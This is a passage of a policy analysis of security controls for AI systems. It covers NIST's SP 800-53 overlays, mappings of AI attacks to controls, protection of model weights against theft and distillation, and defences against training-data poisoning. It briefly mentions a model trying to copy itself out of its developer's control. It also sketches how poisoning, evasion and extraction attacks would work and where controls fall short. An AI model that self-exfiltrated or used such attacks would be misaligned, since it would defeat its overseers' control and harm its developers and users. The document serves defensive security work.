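The taxonomy gives each attack a code. Codes beginning with NISTAML.01 are for attacks on availability, .02 for attacks on integrity, and .03 for attacks on privacy, which include copying a model as well as recovering its training data. For example, evasion is NISTAML.022 and model extraction is NISTAML.031. Some attacks have more than one code because an attacker can use them for different ends. Model poisoning, in which the attacker alters the model itself, is .011 when the aim is to make the model useless and .026 when the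 aim is to make it give wrong answers. Every entry in an overlay cites the codes of the attacks it addresses, so readers can see why a control is included.

Pillitteri and Vassilev give an illustrative list for model poisoning. It contains eleven controls and control enhancements:

- AC-6, least privilege
- CM-2, baseline configuration
- CM-3, configuration change control
- SC-28, protection of information at rest
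- SC-32, system partitioning
- SI-3, malicious code protection
- SI-4, system monitoring
- SI-7, software, firmware and information integrity
- SI-7(1), integrity checks
- SI-10, information input validation
- SR-3, supply chain controls and processes

Ten of the eleven controls are in the moderate baseline. The exception is SC-32, which separates parts of a system from one another. An agency that has implemented the moderate baseline would therefore have only one new control to add against model poisoning, and the rest of the overlay's value would have to come from tailoring the ten it already has. For this reason, NIST keeps the baseline controls that need extra explanation for AI at the second step, instead of dropping all baseline controls.

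At the third step, NIST can reword a control's requirement, fill in its organization-defined parameters, add references and related controls, or expand its discussion (the explanatory text that accompanies each control in SP 800-53). Each entry lists the stages at which it applies: model training, model deployment, model maintenance, or "continuous" for all three.

In the webinar, Pillitteri and Vassilev proposed a risk assessment for each use case, weighing the likelihood and impact of each threat, followed by a comparison with the controls an organisation already had. Instead of making that comparison, the January outline assumes that the moderate baseline is in place, and its three steps do not include rating likelihood or impact. As a result, the controls have no order of priority to guide an agency that cannot afford to add them all at once. SP 800-218A, by contrast, rates its tasks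 as high, medium or low priority.

The baseline assumption also limits which organizations can use the overlays alone. A small company that has never worked with SP 800-53 would need to implement the whole moderate baseline before the AI additions made sense. An agency with a low-impact system would lack AC-6, which the AI guidance builds on. NIST says it intends to revisit the assumption and has asked for alternatives.

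### Two sample workflows

NIST wrote its first overlay around two business processes. In the first, an organisation's system predicts equipment failures from sensor data and automatically issues maintenance work orders. In the second, an employer uses a model to scan résumés, predict which candidates will succeed and carry out the first round of screening. Each process may use a model hosted on the organisation's premises or by a cloud provider. The concept paper had four separate scenarios for these combinations, which NIST has since merged into two.

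The workflows differ in who can supply the data. Maintenance data comes from the organisation's own sensors, so an attacker has to gain access to a sensor or the network behind it. They could then carry out an evasion attack by altering a failing pump's vibration readings until the model classed the pump as healthy. The résumé system accepts files from anyone who applies for a job, so access controls can't block hostile applicants without also blocking honest ones.

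Both organisations also feed results back into their models, which is the kind of closed loop that Booth and colleagues warn about. The maintenance model learns from the repairs that turned out to be necessary, and the recruitment model learns from interviews and hires. An outside attacker trying to poison the recruitment model would need candidates who apply and do well at interview, which is slow and expensive, but an employee who can edit the interview results could poison it in an afternoon. The most useful controls here are therefore ordinary ones that limit who can change records and log the changes.

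NIST says it tailors the selected controls to each use case, but none of the control texts in the outline mentions sensors, résumés or a difference between the two workflows. The full draft may include these details. Without them, the workflows show what the overlay covers but don't help anyone apply a control.

### The eleven drafted controls

The outline contains draft text for eleven controls and control enhancements. Five are already in the moderate baseline and six are not.

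| Control | In moderate baseline | Stage | Attacks cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | Yes | Continuous | Model and data poisoning |
| CM-2, baseline configuration | Yes | Training, maintenance | Targeted and model poisoning |
| CM-4, impact analyses | Yes | Continuous | Evasion |
| RA-5, vulnerability monitoring and scanning | Yes | Continuous | Targeted and model poisoning |
| SA-11(2), threat modelling and vulnerability analyses | No | Training, deployment | Data poisoning, evasion, supply chain attacks |
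| SA-15(1), quality metrics | No | Training, deployment | Evasion |
| SA-15(8), reuse of threat and vulnerability information | No | Training, deployment, maintenance | Evasion |
| SC-5(3), detection of denial-of-service attacks | No | Deployment, maintenance | Model extraction |
| SC-7(10), prevention of exfiltration | No | Deployment, maintenance | Model extraction and other privacy attacks |
| SI-3(8), detection of unauthorised commands | No | Continuous | Model poisoning |
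| SI-4(2), automated tools for real-time analysis | Yes | Continuous | Model extraction |

Targeted poisoning, in the table, means tampering that changes a model's answers for a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest alone.

All eleven gain discussion text. Only RA-5 gains a value for a parameter, and NIST does not reword the requirement of any of them.

Some of the attack codes look provisional. SC-5(3) concerns denial of service, but its entry lists model extraction and no attack on availability. SI-4(2) covers automated methods for identifying poisoning and evasion, but its entry also lists only extraction. None of the eleven entries lists the codes for backdoor poisoning. These are small faults in a discussion draft, but the codes connect each control to a threat, so an agency that used them to check its coverage would get the wrong answer.

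The outline lists a further 48 controls and control enhancements as candidates, with no text yet. They range from event logging (AU-2) and penetration testing (CA-8) to automatic voltage controls for power equipment (PE-9(2)). Several concern input validation, provenance and privacy, which bear mainly on training data. With the eleven drafted entries they make 59, or about 6 per cent of the catalogue. Of these, 23 are in the moderate baseline in SP 800-53B. An agency already using that baseline would therefore have to add up to 36 entries to adopt the whole list, though it may already have some of the privacy controls. NIST stresses that the list is incomplete and invites suggestions for controls that are not in SP 800-53, but proposes none itself.

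#### AC-6: who and what may reach the model

AC-6 already limits the access of users and the processes acting for them. The AI text extends this limit to services, models and pipelines. It suggests that training pipelines, inference services (the programs that run a finished model) and monitoring tools should each have a unique identity, and that service accounts should reach only specific datasets, model files and computing resources. NIST also expects the necessary permissions to change as the system moves from training to use.

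For the résumé system, the training pipeline could read interview results and write a new model to a test area. The service that scores applicants could read the approved model but not replace it, and recruiters could see scores without access to either. An attacker who took over the public-facing scoring service could not use it to alter the model.

Restricting write access helps against the attacks NIST cites, because an attacker needs that access to tamper with a stored model or its training data. An assessor can check the restrictions with familiar methods, by listing the accounts and trying a few forbidden actions. The restrictions do not stop poisoned data that arrives through a permitted route, such as a job application.

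#### CM-4: what a small change might do

CM-4 requires an organisation to analyse the security and privacy effects of a change before making it. NIST adds that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour and make its outputs biased or less accurate. The analysis should therefore cover machine-learning frameworks, libraries, containers and the data pipeline, as well as the model's behaviour.

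Suppose an engineer changes how the maintenance system records a missing sensor reading, from a blank to a zero. If the model learned that very low vibration means a healthy machine, it will now treat any machine with a broken sensor as healthy. A conventional analysis would miss this, because the change opens no network port and gives nobody new access. A careful analyst following the AI text would run the new version on old data and compare the predictions.

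The text does not require that comparison or suggest how large a shift in predictions should stop a change. CM-4(1), a candidate control enhancement, calls for analysing changes in a separate test environment, where an analyst could make the comparison. The text cites evasion as the attack. A careless change could make a model easier to fool, but the greater danger in this example is an accident.

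#### RA-5: when to scan

RA-5 requires an organisation to scan for vulnerabilities at a frequency it chooses, and again when someone reports a new vulnerability that may affect the system. The organisation must also analyse the results and fix real problems within a time it sets. Under the AI overlay, scans should take place when the system is deployed, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals the organisation sets according to its risk assessment.

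The last part still leaves a blank, but the trigger for changes is an improvement because an assessor can compare the dates of new model versions with the dates of scans and see whether a scan is missing. The word "significant" leaves some room for argument, which an agency could settle by stating in its security plan that every retraining is significant.

The discussion text on scanning mentions machine-learning frameworks, specialised libraries that change often, and model files. Scanners mostly compare components with lists of known flaws, so they work well on libraries and can close a route an attacker might use to reach the model. Like the model scans in SP 800-218A, they will usually miss the targeted poisoning and model poisoning that the entry cites.

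#### SI-3(8): commands that are not commands

SI-3(8) is the worst fit of the four. In the original control enhancement, an organisation names certain operating system commands and hardware components, watches for those commands at the interface to the kernel (the core of the operating system), and then issues a warning, records the command or blocks it.

In the AI text, NIST recommends detecting unauthorised activity at every access point of the model, in training and in use. Incoming data should be checked for system-level commands, much as web software checks for SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form. NIST reasons that even a command that could never run is worth detecting, because the attacker may learn from the system's response. The advice is sensible, but the requirement it accompanies, SI-3(8), applies at the kernel. An agency could satisfy that requirement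 as written by logging every forbidden command there, without ever inspecting what goes into the model.

It also gives little protection against the attack it cites. A series of false vibration readings contains only numbers, not commands. The advice would fit more naturally under SI-10, the input validation control, which is among the candidates.

### How much of AI risk the catalogue covers

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, mapped threats to AI onto SP 800-53 before NIST announced COSAiS. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which starts from ATLAS, MITRE's public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. *SAFE-AI* divides an AI system into four elements: the environment (networks, computing and storage), the AI platform, the models and the data. For each of 40 threats, it lists the controls that matter for each element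 and describes the risk that would remain after an organisation applied them.

The resulting list has 100 controls and control enhancements. By Kressel and colleagues' baseline markings, 78 are in the moderate baseline, seven are only in the high baseline and 15 are in none. The 78 include four programme-management controls, which SP 800-53B treats separately because they apply across the whole organisation. These counts strongly support the view that securing an AI system is mostly ordinary security work.

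In the column on remaining risk, Kressel and colleagues expect "little residual risk" only for attacks on the power supply. For evasion, they list three entries, on unusual account activity, unsanctioned information and input validation, all for the platform and none for the model itself. They concede that "carefully crafted malicious input is difficult to prevent". Direct and indirect prompt injection also have no controls in the model column. They write that prompts that do not look malicious may exploit unknown flaws in how a model responds.

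The mapping is imperfect. Two of its entries mention Google's document-reading service and the US tax agency, which suggests that parts of the table began as work on one system. ATLAS has also changed since April 2025. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe its expansion and write that traditional security models remain essential but do not fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces.

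The US Department of Defense has a much longer list. For each phase of an AI system's life, DoD (2025) sets out the main threats, again largely from ATLAS, and the controls to consider for the infrastructure and for the model. The control lists have 15 entries for design, about 200 for development, about 120 for deployment and use, and five for monitoring. About 255 of the entries are distinct, a quarter of the catalogue.

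Some of that length comes from including whole groups of controls. SA-8, on engineering principles, appears with all 33 of its control enhancements, and all 34 apply to the model. One of them is "reduced complexity", and it is unclear how an assessor should interpret this for a model with billions of parameters. The guide also lists 23 threats to a system in use, from inference attacks to theft of intellectual property, next to a single paragraph of mitigations. It doesn't link individual controls to individual threats, so a reader can't tell whether every threat has a control. DoD presents the tables as a reasonable starting point and leaves the choice of controls to each team.

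The mappings agree less than one might expect.

| Mapping | Source of threats | Entries | NIST's eleven drafted controls that it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's outline (predictive AI) | AI 100-2 | 59 | 11 |
| SAFE-AI (all AI) | ATLAS | 100 | 3 |
| DoD guide (all AI) | ATLAS and other analyses | About 255 | 6 |

Of the eleven, only AC-6, CM-2 and RA-5 are also on both of the other lists. MITRE and the Department of Defense both chose SI-3 but not its enhancement, SI-3(8). Of NIST's 59 entries, 19 are among MITRE's 100. The two lists differ partly because NIST often picks a control enhancement where MITRE picks the base control. The people who made the lists also disagreed about how indirect the connection between an attack and a control could be and still count. For model poisoning, Pillitteri and Vassilev named eleven entries, while Kressel and colleagues named only SR-3, on supply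 chain controls, and referred readers elsewhere for insider threats.

A fourth comparison, Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*, is a page on a community website that rates how well SP 800-53 meets each of 243 requirements in an AI security standard from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It rates 37 requirements as fully covered, 161 as substantially covered, 43 as partly covered and two as barely covered, with an average of 74.4 per cent. The average is a poor measure of AI risk because many of the requirements, such as having a policy on audits, would apply to any computer system, and they get the same weight as requirements on attacks against models.

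The lists indicate that the catalogue has many controls for what surrounds a model, such as accounts, storage, networks and suppliers, and far fewer for how the model responds to its input. The number of controls doesn't show how much of the risk they remove.

### What an assessor could check

The practical case for reusing SP 800-53 is strong. Pillitteri and Vassilev expect the controls for AI to be largely similar to those for any software. They point out that many organisations already know these controls and that SP 800-53A has procedures for assessing them. For example, an assessor can check who has permission to change a file of model weights in the same way as for a payroll file. Kressel and colleagues similarly argue that if AI threats are expressed through existing controls, assessors need to change only the affected parts of an assessment plan. A separate rulebook would require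 new training and procedures, and agencies would still need SP 800-53 for the servers that AI systems run on.

A Department of Defense guide shows how an existing approval process can cover an AI model. The infrastructure needs an authorisation to operate, as any system does, but the model doesn't need its own. The model's developers have it assessed, and the evidence, including test results and records of changes, goes into the authorisation file for the whole system. This saves an agency from seeking fresh approval for each new model. But the guide says there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" to which security criteria are sufficient, so the process gives officials little help in judging the evidence.

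The same difficulty affects the overlays. One reason Pillitteri and Vassilev give for the project is the need for guidelines that assessors can apply consistently. Yet the procedures in SP 800-53A are based on a control's requirement, and the discussion only helps to explain it. With one exception, NIST's AI text is all discussion, and much of it uses phrases such as "organizations consider". For CM-4, the assessor would ask whether the agency analysed the change to missing sensor readings for its effects on security and privacy. If the agency can produce an analysis that covers ports and permissions, it has arguably met the requirement, even if nobody ran the model.

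The six entries from outside the moderate baseline would make more difference, because each adds a requirement that is new to the agency. The most promising, SA-15(1), requires developers to define quality metrics and provide evidence of meeting them, and the AI text adds that an organisation is not expected to deploy a model that falls short. An employer could set a minimum accuracy and a limit on how much a résumé's score may change when only its formatting is changed, which would give an assessor something to test. But organisations choose their own metrics, so a lax one can set a standard that any model would pass.

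Defence guidance has drawn similar complaints. Federal News Network's *DoD CIO developing guidance for securing AI systems, data* reports that an AI overlay from the department's chief information office was described as "vague about what to look for". MITRE has tried to solve this problem by writing interview questions for assessors, with the answers they should expect, arranged by control and by system element. Kressel and colleagues also suggest that agencies may need to modify the control descriptions in their security plans. NIST's format allows both rewording and parameters, so the final overlays could be much easier to assess than the outline. For CM-4, adding a sentence that requires comparing the model's outputs before and after a change would help considerably.

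Better wording would not remove every objection, because some failures happen inside the model while all the controls around it are working. For example, a résumé that exploits a quirk of the scoring model arrives through the proper form, from a legitimate account and in an approved format, so it passes every check that SP 800-53 has for it. DoD writes that authorising officials "are not responsible for model performance", though performance metrics should inform their decisions. That division of responsibility is reasonable for ordinary errors, but errors that an attacker can reliably cause are a security problem.

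Monitoring is the usual answer to weaknesses that nobody can find in advance. In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof in support of a security model based on continuous monitoring and updating. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. If this is right, an assessment before launch can't be the main safeguard for an AI system, however good the controls are. The existing catalogue already includes continuous monitoring (CA-7), which is one of the 48 candidates, and NIST marks five of its eleven drafted entries as continuous. These entries don't yet include guidance on what to measure. SI-4(2), for example, calls for alerts when a model's responses fall outside "established parameters", but the organisation has to set those parameters itself.

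### The timetable and the missing drafts

NIST has missed its own dates for the overlays twice. In 2025 it aimed to publish a first draft overlay for comment early in fiscal year 2026, which began that October. Instead, it published the January 2026 outline, where it moved the target for IR 8605 and IR 8605A to the fiscal year's third quarter, which ended on 30 June 2026. Drafts of the other volumes were to follow through 2026 and 2027, and NIST planned to finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources".

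At the end of May 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* listed only the attack taxonomy as a related publication. The project page from early December still lists no draft of any volume. Its latest entry is the 20 October notice renaming the project, and the January outline remains the most recent text. The first drafts are therefore at least five months late, and NIST has not given a reason or a new date.

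Finishing all five reports in 2027 now looks difficult. Each needs a public draft, a comment period and revision, and NIST intends to correct the earlier volumes as it learns from the later ones. The attack codes may also need revising, since NIST published a draft of a new taxonomy in November.

Meanwhile, an agency can tailor some of the controls itself under the ordinary rules. It could copy the new scanning triggers for RA-5 into its security plan, give each pipeline its own identity under AC-6, and add SA-15(1) with its own metrics. Its assessors could borrow MITRE's interview questions. The authorising official would then be relying on the agency's own judgement about which controls its AI system needs, and a shared overlay was supposed to save agencies from having to work that out themselves.

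## Protecting model weights

A developer's most valuable files are usually its model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, explains that training a comparable model takes data, research and a great deal of computing power. It cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now several generations old. A thief who copies the weights avoids nearly all of that cost. They need only enough computers to run the model and a description of its architecture, which they may be able to work out from the weights. The stolen copy also runs without the developer's filters or monitoring.

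Weights are also harder to protect than most trade secrets. A developer that sells access to a model has to keep its weights loaded on servers that handle customer requests over the internet. If someone steals the weights, the developer has no way to disable the copy. According to RAND, at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, has already leaked for good.

The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, which helps the defender because a large transfer is slow and easier to notice. However, an engineer can memorize the architecture, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that a person can pass on some research ideas in a brief conversation. Good weight security therefore protects the finished model but not everything a rival would need to build the next one.

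### What the secure development profile asks

Three tasks in SP 800-218A deal with weights. PS.1.1 covers storing code, which the profile extends to weights. PS.1.3 covers protecting weights and configuration parameters, and PS.2.1 covers letting recipients verify a release. PS.1.1 and PS.1.3 are high priority, and PS.2.1 is medium priority.

| Measure | Task | What it stops | Cost to a research team |
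|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | PS.1.1, PS.1.3 | Theft through an account that has no need for the weights | Access requests, and delays when people change projects |
| Indirect access only | PS.1.1 | Staff or intruders downloading the file | Every experiment must go through an approved service |
| No human access (to consider) | PS.1.1 | Copying by anyone, including administrators | Engineers can't open the weights to investigate a failed run |
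| Separate storage for weights, data and reward models | PS.1.1, PS.1.3 | One break-in exposing everything | More systems to run and connect |
| Encryption | PS.1.3 | Theft of disks and backups | Key management, and a lost key can mean a lost model |
| Hashes and signatures | PS.1.3, PS.2.1 | Undetected tampering or substitution | Very little |
| Multi-party authorisation | PS.1.3 | Theft by one dishonest employee or through one stolen account | Waiting for a colleague to approve |
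| Air gap (no connection to outside networks) | PS.1.3 | Remote attacks | No online tools and no online customers |

A reward model scores another model's answers during training. An attacker who alters it can change what later models learn, which is a good reason to store it separately.

The recommendations on access are not entirely consistent. Booth and colleagues recommend minimising direct access to models, which implies that some people will still have it, but also recommend permitting only indirect access to weights. They also suggest considering a ban on all human access. Permitting only indirect access is probably the most practical option for a research team. A researcher submits a job to a service, which loads the weights, runs the experiment and returns the result, so nobody needs a personal copy.

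The service has to return much less than the whole file. This limit can hinder interpretability researchers, who study how a model works internally and may need to read large parts of the weights. But if the service returned any weights they requested, someone could use it to slowly copy the model. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some thought weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable. The speaker in *Security*, a talk from May 2025, said that some AI developers still kept weights on researchers' laptops.

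A computer has to decrypt encrypted weights before it can calculate with them, so an intruder who controls that computer may be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing reduces this risk by decrypting data only inside protected hardware. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was a strategic next step for weight security, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024. The profile lists encryption without distinguishing between stored weights and weights in use.

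PS.1.1 covers availability as well as confidentiality, and a developer needs backups of earlier versions in case it has to roll back. But every extra copy must also be guarded, and RAND lists less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways attackers get around a strong main system. A developer should protect an archived model as carefully as the current one for as long as the old model is still worth stealing.

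### Open and closed models

Booth and colleagues recommend continuously monitoring the integrity of all model weights, but monitoring confidentiality only for closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Once a developer has published a model's weights, keeping its own copy secret has no benefit. Tampering is still a risk, especially when people share copies through sites the developer does not control.

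PS.2.1 recommends that developers provide cryptographic hashes or digital signatures for a model, its components and its documentation, and that they sign any changes to the model. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file that changes if the file does. An attacker who takes over the download site can replace both the file and the hash displayed beside it. A signature is harder to fake because the attacker would also need the developer's private key. Neither shows that the model is safe, since a developer can sign a model without knowing that it contains a backdoor.

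A model can change from open to closed, or the reverse. A developer that plans to publish a model still needs to keep the weights secret until release, in case safety tests lead it to decide against publishing. A company that fine-tunes an open model on private records has made a closed one. In the grants example, the firm's version may reveal details of old applications even though anyone can download the original model.

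### Copying the file and copying the behaviour

In the overlay outline, the controls most relevant to weight theft are SC-28, which protects stored information, and SC-7(10), which prevents exfiltration. NIST lists SC-28 as a candidate but has not drafted AI-specific text for it. An agency that uses the control now has to decide for itself whether weights count as information to protect. It would do well to name them in the blank where the control specifies what information it covers, along with backups and copies at a cloud provider. SC-28 applies only to information at rest, so it doesn't cover weights in a running server's memory.

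SC-7(10) requires an organisation to prevent the exfiltration of information and to test its defences at a frequency it chooses. The usual techniques include disconnecting unnecessary external connections and watching for unusual volumes of traffic, and they suit a file of several terabytes well. An assessor could test them by putting a dummy file the size of the model on a server and trying to send it out.

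NIST's AI text also calls for boundary protections against the loss of a deployed model's algorithms, data structures and training data "as a function of application usage", which means through the system's ordinary answers. The entry does not mention weights, but it cites model extraction. In a related attack, distillation, the attacker trains a different model on the original's answers. The imitation is usually imperfect, and the attacker still has to pay for training, but does not need to break into the developer's network.

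Controls designed to stop someone copying the weights file do little against either attack. An attacker who collects 10,000 conversations averaging 100 kilobytes each takes one gigabyte, or 0.05 per cent of a two-terabyte weights file, through the same connection that carries other customers' answers. A RAND table of controls lists encryption and restricted access to the weights as defences against model extraction, but neither would stop an attacker with a valid customer account.

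Limits on queries can slow the attacker, who can respond by opening more accounts. A developer can also reveal less in each answer. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the AI developer's own report, describes two such defences. Anthropic summarises the model's reasoning before showing it to users, and for its Fable 5 model it also paraphrases much of the text produced between tool calls. To test the defences, Anthropic fine-tuned other models on conversations from its service. The defences clearly reduced how much those models gained in coding and offensive cyber skills, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate bypass.

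This exfiltration test is much more informative than sending out a dummy file, but far more expensive. NIST suggests looking for places where an attacker could plant data that helps them extract more, and basing the frequency of tests on the sensitivity of the data and the importance of the system. It doesn't specify how much leakage is acceptable. SC-7(10) as written requires preventing exfiltration, but complete prevention is impossible here because every useful answer reveals something about the model. An agency would have to set a limit, such as how well an imitation trained on a given number of answers may perform.

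The outline applies SC-7(10) to deployment and maintenance but not to training, on the grounds that exfiltration may have less impact during development and that ordinary IT methods may prevent it. That may be reasonable for an employer fine-tuning a small résumé model, but it is a poor assumption for a frontier developer, whose complete weights exist before release, when many researchers want access to them. NIST's project page lists model weights among the components its overlays will address, so the planned volume for AI developers could correct the omission.

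### Which attackers the guidance would stop

Neither SP 800-218A nor the overlay outline specifies which attackers the protections should withstand. SP 800-218A calls for "risk-proportionate" measures around weights and leaves each organisation to judge its own risk. RAND warns that organisations using such flexible frameworks can reach very different conclusions about how much security they need. Those differences are less tolerable when a stolen model could endanger other people than when a company mainly risks its own money.

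RAND proposes five cumulative security levels (SL), each defined by the attackers a system can probably resist. It also suggests measures for each level, including compliance with existing government standards.

| Level | Attackers it should resist | Examples of weight protection | Government standard included |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic encryption and access logs | None for weights |
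| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers, with all copies monitored | SSDF |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Interfaces that resist copying; multi-party authorisation | SP 800-171, for contractors holding sensitive government information |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Confidential computing; hardware limits on output | FedRAMP High |
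| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated network | Protection equivalent to top-secret compartmented information |

Among the measures in SP 800-218A, least privilege and encryption begin at SL1, indirect access and multi-party authorisation belong to SL3, and a full air gap belongs to SL5. Recommendation PS.1.3.R4 gives both encryption and air gaps as examples, so a firm that only encrypts its weights could report that it has followed the recommendation. A firm that interprets the profile loosely would therefore reach about SL2, while a strict interpretation would cover much of SL3 and a few parts of the higher levels.

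The overlay outline starts from the moderate baseline, which does not account for insiders or advanced persistent threats, so it also sits near SL2, though many of its controls would contribute to SL3. Adopting a stricter catalogue would not by itself establish a security level, since FedRAMP High is just one of several dozen measures in RAND's SL4 benchmark, and RAND cautions that its benchmarks are estimates. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

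The profile's measures work against some attackers but fail against others. If a criminal group steals a researcher's password, indirect access lets the group submit jobs but not download the weights. Under multi-party authorisation, a dishonest employee would need an accomplice to take the file. But a foreign intelligence service that exploits an unknown flaw in the server running the model can bypass the approval process and read the decrypted weights from memory. The developer then has to notice the transfer or physically limit it, and the profile recommends monitoring but no limit on how fast data can leave.

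Some outside guidance goes further but doesn't settle on one standard. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers protect unreleased weights with the Cybersecurity Framework, an approximate equivalent such as SP 800-172, or the high baseline of SP 800-53. These options differ greatly. The Cybersecurity Framework lets an organisation set its own targets, while NIST wrote SP 800-172 to help contractors resist advanced persistent threats. The high baseline is detailed but doesn't include SC-7(10) or AC-3(2) (dual authorisation), so a developer would have to add both.

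The security level a developer needs may also rise over time. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with few resources more capable. RAND's estimates of what each group of attackers can do date from 2024, so a developer that relies on them should check whether criminals can now carry out attacks that once required a state.

### An overlay for the strongest attackers

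*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines its threat much more clearly. It aims to protect a leading developer against an operation comparable to 1,000 skilled people working for years with up to $1 billion and the infrastructure of a state. The draft, from a non-profit group called the SL5 Task Force, is a partial overlay on SP 800-53. The group chose SP 800-53 because high-security organisations already use it and an overlay shows clearly what they would have to add. Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and chips, so that developers could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

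The draft calls for keeping weights in isolated sections of a private network, called weight enclaves. Only tested and signed software may run there, and researchers cannot write and run code interactively. At least two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights. For SC-28(3), which protects cryptographic keys, Thiergart and colleagues specify storing the keys in hardware that the host computer can't access.

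Their version of SC-7(10) is the clearest contrast with NIST's. It adds a physical cap on the rate at which data can leave an enclave, so theft would take too long even if nobody noticed it. The minimum time to copy a file is

time = file size ÷ outbound rate

A two-terabyte file contains 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Transferring it out would take about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but about 185 days at one megabit per second. A thief might first shrink the file by storing each number less precisely. If that cut the file to a quarter of its size, the slower transfer would take about 46 days, so the developer has to set the bandwidth cap based on the smallest version worth stealing.

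A cap of one megabit per second allows roughly 20,000 words of plain text a second, which might suit an internal research team but not a service with millions of customers. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing the model's reasoning from answers before they leave the enclave. The cap works only when the weights are much larger than the outputs the organisation needs, and it doesn't stop people learning from the outputs it lets through. Some of RAND's experts considered rate limits in general extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use.

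Training across several sites would be even harder. Computers at different sites normally exchange large amounts of data during training, but if a transfer exceeds the cap, the draft requires staff to carry the data on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make such training infeasible and list it as an open question. They also doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. Current AI chips are another weak point because commercial designs for confidential computing are not intended to withstand physical attacks.

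The draft also covers a model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's control. It treats this as a kind of insider threat but does not yet include specific measures against it. The bandwidth cap should help anyway, since it applies whether a person or a model starts the transfer.

Serving outside customers from such a facility remains difficult. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built SL5 sites that use data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. In exchange for security, the sites would have limited connectivity and fixed software. These limits would be hard to accept for a developer that releases new features every week, but might suit a government running a model for a small group of officials.

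### What Anthropic reported in 2026

Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, though Thiergart and colleagues note that contributors do not necessarily endorse it. Anthropic's own AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections are set to a lower standard, meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, they do not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who use new chains of unknown software flaws. Anthropic stated that no frontier developer, including itself, can currently stop those attackers.

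The August report lists ten controls on weights, including approval by two people, restrictions on which programs may run, hardware security keys and limits on outgoing bandwidth. Several match the measures in SP 800-218A, which does not mention bandwidth limits. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so outsiders can see which controls are in place but cannot tell how much protection they provide.

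ASL-3 resembles RAND's SL3 but leaves out the insiders who are harder to defend against. Anthropic narrowed the standard in May 2025 to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, where it had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Critics doubt that Anthropic meets even the narrower standard. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on an online forum, argues that corporate espionage teams at Amazon and Google, whose data centres Anthropic uses, could extract its weights without much difficulty, though at great risk to the two companies' businesses. The argument rests on inference about the data centres, but a developer that rents its computers does have to trust their owner or use hardware that keeps the owner out.

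Anthropic expects protecting model weights to become harder. It is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and attackers' abilities are improving faster than defences. If its efforts against distillation and misuse stop attackers from getting what they want through the service, those attackers may also have more reason to steal the weights.

An incident in April 2026 shows why the difference between being able to query a model and having its weights matters. Contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key that let them query Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it and that nobody accessed the weights. If the contractors had copied the weights, cancelling the key would not have stopped them from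 using the models.

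## Protecting training data

The contractors in the April incident worked for data-labelling companies, which supply AI developers with training examples. Such contractors can do harm without access to the model weights. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), a joint information sheet from security agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, explains that anyone who can tamper with the data can change how a model makes decisions.

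An employee could tamper with the training data for the résumé-screening model from the overlay outline by changing the recorded outcome from "rejected" to "hired" on a few hundred old applications from one college. After the next retraining, the model would probably favour that college's graduates. A reviewer who read the code would find nothing wrong because nobody had changed it, and the change log would show only a routine retraining.

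Confidentiality is also a concern because a model's answers can reveal records that the user has no right to open, as with the grants assistant.

### What SP 800-218A asks of developers

Under PS.1.2, developers protect all training, testing, fine-tuning and aligning data from unauthorised access and changes. Booth and colleagues recommend continuously monitoring the integrity of all this data and the confidentiality of any that is not public. They also suggest storing the data securely for future reference, where feasible. A developer who finds a backdoor can then search the old data for its source, but must hold sensitive records for longer than training requires.

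PS.1.2 would make the employee's tampering harder, but it doesn't address data that was already bad when it arrived. PW.3.1 covers that case. Developers should verify the data's integrity and, where known, its provenance (its origin and history), and look for poisoning, bias, tampering and homogeneity (too little variety). Booth and colleagues suggest methods such as anomaly detection, filtering and fact-checking, but leave the choice to the developer. They also suggest considering a human review.

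Under PW.3.2, developers should track where data came from and document which data has no known origin. Booth and colleagues accept that verification is sometimes impossible but still consider the record useful. If a model behaves unexpectedly, developers can at least start by checking the data with no known origin.

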